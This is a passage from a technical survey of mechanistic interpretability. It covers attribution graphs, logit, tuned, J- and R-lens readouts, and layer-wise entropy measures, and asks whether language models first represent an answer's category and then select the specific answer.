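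Heads are coarse units. One of the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b is important for both sports and countries, for example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced finer units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. They trained a replacement for its MLPs made up of 30 million *features*, of which only a few are active at any one time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. An *attribution graph* shows which active features raised which others and, eventually, the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t as

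A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active s is and w_(s→t) is the weight of all the linear paths between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its input, just as the contributions in direct logit attribution add up to a logit.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped related features by hand and found two lines of influence. In one, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that makes the names of capitals in general more likely, which they labelled "say a capital". Both lines raised the score of "Austin", partly through another group labelled "say Austin". In the terms used here, "say a capital" represents the expected category, "say Austin" represents the resolved answer, and "Texas" is a step on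 the way to it.

They then tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, which meant setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model now gave the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.
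- Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led the model to give words that are not capitals.

With Dallas inhibited, the model kept the answer's category but lost the answer itself. A lens reading that showed a list of state capitals would be consistent with both this condition and normal recall. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The same capital-related features could apparently combine with a different state. Substituting places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Some of the changes in other features follow automatically from how the intervention works, so the changes in the model's answers are better evidence.

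The separation is incomplete even here. Some Dallas features also raised "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features tied to Jordan supported "basketball", as did a general "say a sport" path triggered by the word "sport". This matches the split between subject and relation in Pythia. Lindsey and colleagues call a large share of most graphs "boring". On an addition problem, for example, many features only make a number more likely and do not help explain which number.

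### What a contribution leaves out

A component's share of a logit is easily mistaken for the amount by which the logit would fall without it. The two differ because removing a component changes the length of the vector, and normalization then rescales everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared them. For a component c and a final vector r,

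attributed share = w·(c/σ), with σ fixed at its original value

direct effect = w·norm(r) − w·norm(r − c)

For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the attributed share differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalization, the error was zero. Comparing two countries within one component is safer than comparing two components, because the same σ divides both countries' scores.

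The shares also add up only when they are measured in logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) offers a way to divide the change in probability exactly, including the effect of the softmax. But the probability of "Italy" still depends on both the probability of the category and the probability of "Italy" within that category.

Later components can undo what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six heads in the third layer of a small four-layer model mostly erased the output of a head in the first layer. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution shows the early head raising the score of "bottom" relative to "top". It did the same when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so the effect did not depend on the cupboard sentence. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, but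 they recommend that researchers generally try prompts with different correct answers and replace activations to measure real effects.

A small share can be just as misleading, because a component may act through others. Niwa and colleagues took what the last token copied from the year in one prompt and added it to a prompt with a different year. This restored 37% to 49% of the first year's answer's lead over the second's, but at most 1% when they held the last token's MLPs at their outputs from before the addition. The copied information had almost no direct effect on the choice of answer, but the MLPs turned it into a preference for the answer that matched the year. The MLPs in Pythia-2.8b seemed only to boost a category when judged by their direct contribution, but Chughtai and colleagues note that for some relations these MLPs also had indirect effects that depended on the subject.

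Attribution graphs include many of these indirect routes, but they are incomplete in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues put whatever the features do not reproduce into "error nodes", which have effects but are not themselves explained. They also prune each graph to make it readable, typically keeping about a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including Dallas, are among these successes.

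The graphs' most serious limitation for telling category from answer is that they take the attention pattern as given. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the letter B in the prompt and features that promote "B" as the output. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Interventions suggested that separate "correct answer" features influenced the choice through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them.

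## Evidence from reading words layer by layer

Attribution traces a final score back to its sources, whereas applying a lens to the running total at every layer shows which words score highest at each depth. This can suggest an order of events. If country names as a group reach the top of the list at layer 12 and "Italy" scores well above the others at layer 20, the model appears to have represented the category before it found the answer. Several studies report sequences like this. The strength of their evidence depends partly on the lens, because each kind distorts the early layers differently.

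### Options first, then a choice

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They began with Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions. They describe this as guessing and then refining. Early layers have little information about the context, so a very common word is the best single guess.

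They then gave the models four tasks with a fixed set of answers, including a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and labelling text as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four worked examples. As described earlier, the permitted answers rose to the top in the first phase, and the model chose among them in the second, with Pythia leaning towards "A" and "positive". On the exam, Pythia's leading letter kept changing during the second phase. The other models had similar leanings, and GPT2-XL's were extreme.

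To check the two phases without a lens, the researchers ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment prompt and saved the vector at the position where the answer comes next. They pasted it into the same layer and position while the model processed an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. The exam question was intact at all the earlier tokens, so later layers could still get the allowed answers from them. When they pasted the vector into a later layer, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

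This confirms that the vector at the last position begins to determine the category partway through the network. It is weaker evidence about the choice of label within that category, because the test measures only which set the output belongs to, not whether "positive" was the right label for the text the vector came from.

The researchers also used the lens to estimate where the first phase ends, which they took to be the first layer where the permitted answers fill the top ranks. This estimate agreed with the pasting experiment in three of the models. For Llama3-8B it was too late, partly because "neutral" ranked high in the middle layers although the task offered only "positive" and "negative". In one example, "neutral" still ranked second at layer 28 of 32. Llama3-8B had apparently raised sentiment labels in general, rather than just the two in the prompt.

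*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with letters. It used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions whose options were labeled A to D, 1 to 4, or with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. The worked examples in each prompt used the same labels as the question. With the unusual letters, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29 of 32 and layer 23 of 28, respectively. With numbers, the probability of A to D stayed negligible. The models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments could have copied the options from the prompt, but copying cannot explain A to D here because the prompt did not use those labels. In these two models, the expected category therefore seems to come partly from how multiple-choice questions usually look.

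Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested the choice of letter by copying the last token's vector from one version of a question into another version where the right answer had a different letter. In Olmo, copying at layer 24 had the decisive effect on which letter the model gave. The logit lens showed the largest gains for that letter later, at layers 26 and 29, so the choice influenced the output before it was easy to read with the lens.

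With the unusual letters, pasting carried the new symbol across only from layer 29 onwards. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, Olmo selects "the second option" before it has the right set of symbols. A lens would show A to D replaced by Q, Z, R and X, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the category came before the choice.

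Readings of factual recall are less informative on this point. Gupta and colleagues tracked the rank of the token the model eventually gave, on questions it answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first appeared at around layer 15. For three-token answers, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow, as "New York" does for "City". But these rankings leave out wrong answers of the same kind, so they cannot show whether the right city was rising in rank or cities in general were.

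### From a kind of thing to an instance

Some J-lens readings seem to move from a category to one of its members. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". "Fruit" appeared at intermediate layers, along with words such as "imagine" and "thoughts". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" ranked just below it. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly".

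"Orange" is a member of the category here, but it isn't a resolved answer in the sense used above. The instruction doesn't specify which citrus fruit, so "orange" is probably just the model's default. "Fruits" was also in the instruction, and the researchers found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

The same applies to an experiment in which the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model named the item, the J-lens ranked ten candidates in much the same order as the model's output did. This agreement held across fourteen categories and was stronger in later layers. The lens can evidently track a model's preferences within a category. But every sport fits the request equally well, so the ranking reflects which answers the model favours by default.

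Arithmetic is a better test because the question determines the answer. The earlier example went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as the model worked out 3² − 2. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had to pass through 21 and 42 to reach 49. All three numbers were absent from the readout for the first third of the network, then climbed together. They separated about 71% of the way through, where 21 reached the top, followed a little later by 42 and in the final layers by 49. Because the chart follows only these three numbers, their joint climb could just reflect numbers in general becoming more likely. But a general rise would not bring them to the top in the order of the calculation.

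A spread of candidates can also contain information about the answer. The researchers asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the early layers gave "lines", "sentence" and "length", and the intermediate layers gave "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Seeing Spain and Peru next to Italy would suggest little more than that the answer is a country, but 39 and 41 are close to the correct count. If the model had only expected a number, nothing would explain why the candidates cluster around 40. Another possible explanation is that 40 is a common line width, in which case the cluster would stay around 40 when the line got longer.

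The word lists described earlier also show how quickly one category can replace another in a readout. After the single word "shark", the J-lens gave "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", a mixture of other animals and things connected with sharks. After eight animals, animal names dominated. When the list turned to colours, one colour word displaced most of the animals. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were in the readout at any comma.

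In these counts, Gurnee and colleagues treated a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any layer of the middle band. One layer's top 25 cannot include eighty animals, so the nearly complete family they found must be spread over several layers. A single layer contained only one or two of the unrelated words. Pooling layers this way can make a category look fuller than it is in any single layer.

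### An expectation with no word for it

A model can expect a category even when the category's name is missing from the J-lens words. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage that set up an adjective as the next word, preceded by one of two questions. When the question asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top ten J-lens words anywhere in the passage. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

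With a passage that called for the past tense, "past" likewise appeared only when the question was about when the events took place. The model's next word was grammatical in every case, so the model must have represented the requirement somehow, but the requirement's name was readable only when the task called for naming it.

This also happens with quantities. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the readout contained no number words. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt and the model answered "46". Across eleven passages, numbers were almost never readable in the continuation task but were common when the model had to report the count or work with it.

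For the Colosseum prompt, the model may therefore strongly expect a country even if the word "country" is missing from the readout. The total probability of country names is a better measure because it does not depend on the model having a readable label for the category. It can still miss an expectation that the lens does not translate into words.

### How each lens affects the result

The logit lens assumes that the model uses the same coordinates in every layer, so its readings can be systematically wrong if the coordinates drift between layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The lens may therefore fail to show a category at layer 5 even if the model represents it there.

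Gupta and colleagues got very different tokens from the same early-layer vectors depending on which lens they used. The tuned lens gave mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens gave mostly rare ones. The researchers attribute the rare tokens to the logit lens failing to decode those layers, and suggest that rare tokens dominate simply because there are tens of thousands of them.

The tuned lens has a different bias, which follows from its training. Write p_x for the model's final output on text x, and q(h) for the lens's output on vector h. If the lens could take any form, the average KL divergence from the final output would be lowest when

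q(h) = average of p_x over the texts x that lead to h

Training pushes a real tuned lens towards this formula, though the lens can only approximate it. Suppose a vector encodes "a country comes next" and nothing about the landmark. The best the lens can do is average the model's final outputs over all texts that lead to this vector. If those outputs average 10% for France and 6% for Italy, the lens will give these same probabilities for every landmark. The readout then has a default member, France, even though the vector contains no ranking of countries.

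When a vector contains almost no usable information, the same averaging gives the most common words in the language. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in the first layers and tested whether the lens caused it. In one check, the average probability that the lens gave each token matched the average at the final layer, but the training objective favors this match whatever the vectors contain. In a stronger check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. So the pattern doesn't come only from common words dominating the training. But this result doesn't show that the early layers themselves promote "the", since a lens that can recover little about the context should still predict common words.

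The same doubt applies to the lean towards "A" in the middle layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues provide some independent support for it. They saw an early preference for "A" at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B using the logit lens, which isn't trained in this way. The lean towards "positive" is less doubtful because it lasted to the end of the network, where a lens has almost nothing left to predict.

The tuned lens can also skip intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model had to work out a step without writing it down, the tuned lens tended to give the final answer instead of that step. If a vector encodes Texas and the question asks for its capital, "Austin" is already predictable, and training rewards the lens for predicting it. The category or intermediate step may then never appear in the readout.

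The J-lens is supposed to avoid this. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, uses the concept of basketball to explain how a Jacobian differs from a regression. A regression finds whatever usually accompanies basketball by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian gives the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball" to the vector, too little to trigger that further processing. The reviewer reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B but expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce various false positives.

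A mathematical analysis complicates this contrast. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the function f that takes a vector h to the average of the final-layer vectors at its own token and all later ones. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

average of the Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression of f on h. In the Gaussian case, the J-lens therefore uses the same slope as a regression that predicts the model's future outputs, and it would pick up the same associations.

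A one-dimensional example shows why the distribution matters. Let f(h) = h³. If h is a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always close to 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3 but the regression slope is about 1. So whether the J-lens avoids skipping ahead depends partly on how far the distribution of real vectors is from Gaussian. Features that are off most of the time may make that distribution quite non-Gaussian, which would help explain why the J-lens and the tuned lens give different results in practice.

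Yan and colleagues measured two sources of error in Qwen3-8B: the curvature of f, which no linear map can reproduce, and the departure from a Gaussian. Both were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output, which they suggest is why the J-lens fails in early layers. Barez and colleagues report that in Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

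The J-lens also mixes words that the model is about to write with concepts it may use later. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. Some of these pairs link a token to itself and mainly concern the next word. Others involve a few tokens that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest fifth of the pairs raised the average number of layer-and-position cells with the right intermediate concept in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. But when the researchers left out each token's effect on itself, hoping to isolate the concepts, the average fell to 15.0. They describe the work as unfinished. For now, "Italy" in a J-lens readout at the last token may be a prediction of the next word, a concept in use, or both.

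Results may also depend on the model. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all eleven layers tested. In the first seven layers, it ranked the correct answer below 1,000th place. Building the lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

The R-lens is a modified version of the J-lens that is meant to make early layers readable. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) credits it to Blank and colleagues. The J-lens works backwards through all the later layers, and errors can build up as it does. The R-lens simplifies this backward step without changing the model's ordinary computation. For example, it treats the normalization factor as a constant and replaces the nonlinear part of each MLP with a linear function that depends on the current input.

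*R-lens*, the post that introduced the method, compares how early words appear with the R-lens and with the J-lens. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appears at the token "Jordan" by layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

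Differences of this size make it risky to compare the layer at which a category appears under one lens with the layer at which an answer appears under another. They also matter for interpreting words that appear early. As with "Colosseum", the model has not yet read the relation when it reaches "Jordan", so the relation can't explain why "basketball" appears there, although "athlete" already suggests sports. An early "Japan" at "sushi" could reflect an association between words that often occur together, or an intermediate answer that the model later uses. The post offers some evidence that models use the intermediate answer. Across 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for that answer reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did on nearly all the models.

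### Whether the model uses the spread

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that a model can carry several candidates forward and work on all of them at once. When it has to give the first letter of the colour of a banana, it may activate "yellow", "brown" and "green" in the middle layers and then the letters y, b and g in the same order of strength. On their account, a readout with many countries, treated so far as a sign that the model has the category but not the answer, may instead show candidates that the model is working on.

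They tested this on 6,547 two-step questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where a person was born. With the logit lens, they read the logits of 117 countries at each layer. Call this list A₁, and call the logits of the possible final answers at the last layer A₂. They proposed that

A₂ ≈ Q₂ A₁

where the matrix Q₂ depends on the type of question but not on the person. They estimated Q₂ by regression for each of 14 question types and tested it on questions left out of the estimate. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country logits explained more than half of the variation in the final answers' logits on average. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, the figure at layer 25 was 86%. The country logits in the middle layers were also better predictors, on average, than the logits of the final answers at the same layers.

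The researchers then used 100 invented names, for which the model could not have stored a birthplace. The matrices estimated from real people still explained more than 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes. So the relative scores of the countries in a readout predict the final answer even when the model has no fact to retrieve. The simpler interpretation, that these countries only represent "some country", gives no obvious reason why their scores would do so.

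The correlations could have other causes, however. The earlier split of a country's logit, z_c(x) = a(x) + b_c + s_c(x), helps to separate them. Suppose some prompts raise the logits of all countries, making a(x) high, and also raise the logits of all possible final answers. A regression on raw logits would then show a relationship that doesn't depend on which countries have the highest logits. Subtracting each prompt's average country logit from its country logits, and doing the same for the final answers, would remove this relationship.

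Shalev and colleagues also ranked the countries by their logits and found that the matching final answers had a closely related order at the last layer. They averaged over the whole dataset before calculating the correlation, so the fixed preferences b_c could contribute. If the model favours both France and Paris whatever the person's name, the two rankings will agree even if the model doesn't use one to reach the other. For real people, ordinary retrieval could also explain the result, because a model that finds one country and then its calling code would produce a strong correlation without using the other candidates.

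Changing the scores of the runners-up could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose France leads in a question about a capital city, and an experimenter moves some of the score from Brazil to Peru without changing France's score. If the spread only represents the category, the final answer scores should hardly change. If the second step works on all the candidates, Lima's score should rise and Brasília's should fall. Shalev and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they state that their analysis does not show direct causality.

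Reading more layers would not settle whether a layer holds a retrieved answer or only the expected category. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) extended trained lenses to attention and MLP outputs throughout large models. They found that the components where a behaviour was easiest to read were not necessarily the ones where an intervention changed it most.

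## Entropy as a test of whether an answer is settled

"Italy" can rank first in a readout with 3% of the probability or with 90%, so the order of the words does not show how the probability is spread among them. Entropy summarises the spread in one number, which is high when many words are about equally likely and low when one word dominates. Entropy can fall from one layer to the next because the model has only identified the category, or because it favours a default member. A fall is therefore not enough to show that the model is settling on an answer, although researchers often take it as a sign of this.

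### Splitting the entropy

Write p(y) for the probability that a lens gives to token y at some layer. The entropy of the readout, in bits, is

H = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

This is the average of −log₂ p(y) over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For a country, the earlier identity for p(Italy) splits that quantity in two:

−log₂ p(Italy) = −log₂ p(country) − log₂ p(Italy given country)

Doing the same for every token and averaging gives the chain rule for entropy:

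H = H_category + p(country) H_country + p(other) H_other

H_category is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a country, and it can't exceed 1 bit. H_country is the entropy among countries, and it depends only on each country's share of the total country probability. H_other is the corresponding entropy for all other tokens.

Only H_country measures uncertainty about which country is the answer, and total entropy can fall a lot while H_country stays the same. In the earlier example, a layer added 5 to every country's logit and raised the countries' combined probability from 2% to about 75%. If 40 countries share that probability evenly and 10,000 other words share the rest evenly, total entropy falls from 13.3 bits to 8.1, but H_country stays at 5.3 bits.

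Three made-up readings each give 80% of the probability to 40 countries and spread the other 20% evenly over 1,000 other words. In the first, the countries have equal shares. In the second, Italy has 90% of the country probability because the prompt mentions the Colosseum, and the other 39 countries share the rest evenly. The third has the same probabilities as the second, but Italy gets its 90% whatever landmark the prompt mentions.

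| Reading | Category uncertainty | Within-category entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 40 countries | 0.7 bits | 5.3 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Italy, because of the Colosseum | 0.7 bits | 1.0 bit | 3.5 bits |
| Italy, whatever the landmark | 0.7 bits | 1.0 bit | 3.5 bits |

The even spread has a within-category entropy of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. When Italy leads, the entropy is about 1 bit, made up of 0.47 bits for whether the answer is Italy and 0.53 bits (0.1 × log₂ 39) for which other country it might be. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, converts entropy into an effective number of candidates by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. This gives 40 candidate countries for the even spread and about two when Italy leads.

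Within-category entropy therefore separates an undecided reading from a settled one. It can't separate a retrieved answer from a default, because both give the same distribution and differ only in what would happen if the subject changed.

### Entropy over the whole vocabulary

Most layer-by-layer studies measure total entropy. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the entropy of the full distribution, which gives each prediction an "entropy profile". They interpret a rise as *expansion*, in which the model adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as *pruning*.

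To check this, they defined the candidates at a layer as the smallest set of tokens that together hold more than 60% of the probability. In two Llama and two Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in the size of this set had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates. Entropy is a reasonable stand-in for the number of candidates, but the candidates can be of any kind. In the table, the even spread has about 30 candidates by this definition, and the two readings led by Italy each have one.

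Expansion can occur even when the model narrows down the kind of answer. If "the" holds nearly all the probability at one layer and 40 countries share it evenly at the next, the total entropy rises from about 0 to 5.3 bits. This rise would count as expansion, although the model has moved from a common word to the right category.

The profiles also depend heavily on things other than the question. Across 12 models, they grouped by model family even when the prompt was blank. GPT models started with high entropy that gradually fell, whereas in Llama models entropy started low, rose and stayed high through a long middle stretch, then fell at the end. A late fall in a Llama model may therefore be normal for that family and have little to do with the Colosseum question. The profiles also varied enough with output format that a simple classifier could use them to tell whether a model was writing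 a poem, a scientific text or a chat log, with an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random one from another, so guessing gives 0.5.) The same kind of classifier was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the layers with the largest changes in entropy matter, by skipping them while the model answered MMLU questions. In both Llama models, skipping the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. Expansion layers also mattered more than pruning layers in most of the Gemma models, but pruning layers mattered more in Gemma2-2B-it. The researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, even if the four letters had little total probability. Losing only the answer category would therefore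 not have lowered accuracy, so skipping the layer must have disrupted the choice of letter. The layer is necessary for that choice, though the model may make the choice in a later layer.

Entropy profiles alone cannot show whether a model is giving a default answer, even when several subjects are compared. Entropy stays the same when two tokens exchange probabilities, which Ali and colleagues consider an advantage because tokens have no natural order. A model that answers "Italy" for both the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower could therefore have the same two profiles as one that answers "Italy" and then "France". Detecting a default also requires recording the most probable token.

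### Predicting whether an answer is right

If entropy shows that a model has retrieved an answer, it should help predict which answers are right. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *TriLens* to build a detector of wrong answers. At every layer, they applied the logit lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and kept only the three entropies. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this gives 84 numbers per answer. They then trained a small neural network on labelled examples to separate right answers from wrong ones.

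Across three models and four question-answering datasets, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. It beat six other methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on average scored 0.12 higher than ICR Probe, the strongest earlier detector in the comparison. With the residual stream's entropy alone, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, and adding either of the other two entropies improved it in every combination.

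All three are total entropies, and measuring each module separately doesn't distinguish narrowing to a category from selecting an answer within it. A module's output could become more concentrated because it favours countries in general, as the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b did, or because it favours the wrong country.

The detector may also use signals that have little to do with settling on an answer. The entropies come from a pass in which each answer was fed to the model, so the answer's wording could affect them. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the most informative single layer of the residual stream was layer 1 on one dataset and layer 2 on another. The model seems unlikely to have retrieved an answer by then. On TriviaQA, where the model has no supporting passage and must rely on what it has learned, the most informative was layer 40, which fits retrieval better.

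In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recorded the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each layer, along with three features of the token the model eventually produced: its rank, whether it was among the most probable tokens, and its negative log-probability. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether the answer was correct. With the logit lens, the AUROC across six models ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU.

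Entropy and negative log-probability at the last layer were the most useful individual features on TriviaQA. But classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than classifiers that used only the last one, so readings from the earlier layers added information. The practical benefit varies. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier was right 77% of the time, while always predicting "correct" would have been right 74%.

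The features that track a token through the layers can show "Italy" rising, which entropy alone cannot, but they don't show whether "Italy" would also have risen for another landmark. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested for defaults, and their labels would not reveal them, because a default that happens to be right is labeled correct. A detector that predicts correctness well could therefore classify such a default as a retrieved answer.

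An early fall in entropy is poor evidence that an answer is right, because studies differ on whether right or wrong answers settle earlier. Yang and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to keep a higher entropy across the layers, but Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, found that correct solutions to maths problems tended to settle later than incorrect ones. They recorded the first of several sampled layers at which the entropy fell to 0.36 bits or below, and averaged its depth over all the tokens in a solution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 problems, 17% of the solutions that settled earliest were correct, compared with 41% of those that settled latest. Depth separated correct from incorrect solutions only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The averages also include every routine word in a long solution, so they may be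 a poor measure of when the model found the final number.

### Entropy among the permitted answers

Within-category entropy is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the prompt lists the whole category. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) takes the logits of a personality test's seven options, A to G, at each layer and computes the entropy over those seven alone. This excludes uncertainty about whether the model will answer with a letter at all. But personality questions have no correct answer, so falling entropy can only show a growing preference.

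The same paper adds a "confidence gap", the difference in probability between the top two options, because entropy doesn't measure this difference directly. In the table above, Italy has 90% of the country probability and the entropy is 1.0 bit, but an even split between Italy and Greece would also give 1 bit. The gap is about 90 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. It therefore distinguishes a settled answer from an undecided one when their entropies are equal, but it is no better than entropy at detecting a default.

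Wrong answers can settle in much the same way as right ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models and 11 datasets, and rescaled the probabilities of the answer labels to add up to 1. This is a within-category measure, but of probability rather than entropy. The probability of the model's final choice rose abruptly at similar layers whether that choice was right or wrong. After the rise, it was somewhat lower for wrong answers, which also tended to settle slightly later, but both differences were small.

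Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used only the logit lens's ranking of the four option letters. In Qwen3-4B, this ranking kept changing until layer 25 and was mostly stable after that. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy jumped from 26% to 87% at that layer. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the average rank of the model's eventual choice improved from 2.2 to 1.05 at the same layer. The choice was then almost as settled as on CommonsenseQA, but accuracy had risen only from 24% to 40%.

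A preference for the letter "A" would also count as a settled answer in such measurements. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, controlled for this when they asked three models whether news articles were real or fake. They varied which word was option A, so a fixed preference for the letter could not look like a consistent judgement.

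Singh and colleagues also show that confidence can come from the wrong part of the prompt. They used articles in which fake news imitated CNN or *The New York Times* and real news imitated tabloids. Accuracy fell from 59% to 89% on the original articles to between 31% and 41% on the most damaging versions, which is worse than guessing. Confidence stayed near 95% on the dataset whose layers they plotted for this comparison. They suggest that the models were relying on style. If so, a sharply peaked readout and an answer that depended on the article did not mean that the model had judged whether the story was true.

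### When entropy is high although the answer is settled

A model may have settled on Italy without settling on how to write it. Tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, or in capitals, and "Italia" may be another option. If four such forms each hold a quarter of the country probability, the within-category entropy is 2 bits. That is twice the figure for the reading in which Italy held 90%, although here no other country has any probability at all. The chain rule applies again:

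entropy over tokens = entropy over answers + average entropy over the spellings of each answer

Summing the probabilities of all forms of a name before computing the entropy removes the second term. Few studies do this at the token level. TriviaQA accepts "Umbrella", "Parasol" and several other forms for one of its questions. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to recognise correct answers in other wordings, but the entropies they gave their classifier still counted different forms as separate answers.

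Formatting also raises the total entropy. Suppose "Italy" has half the probability, and the other half is split equally among a line break, a quotation mark, "the" and "modern", any of which the model might write before the name. The total entropy is 2 bits, but the within-category entropy is zero because "Italy" is the only country. Full-vocabulary measures are especially prone to this problem in the middle layers, where Singh and colleagues found that the top token was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. In their experiments, confidence over the full vocabulary agreed closely with confidence over A and B alone on the large effects at the last layer.

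### When the lens distorts the entropy

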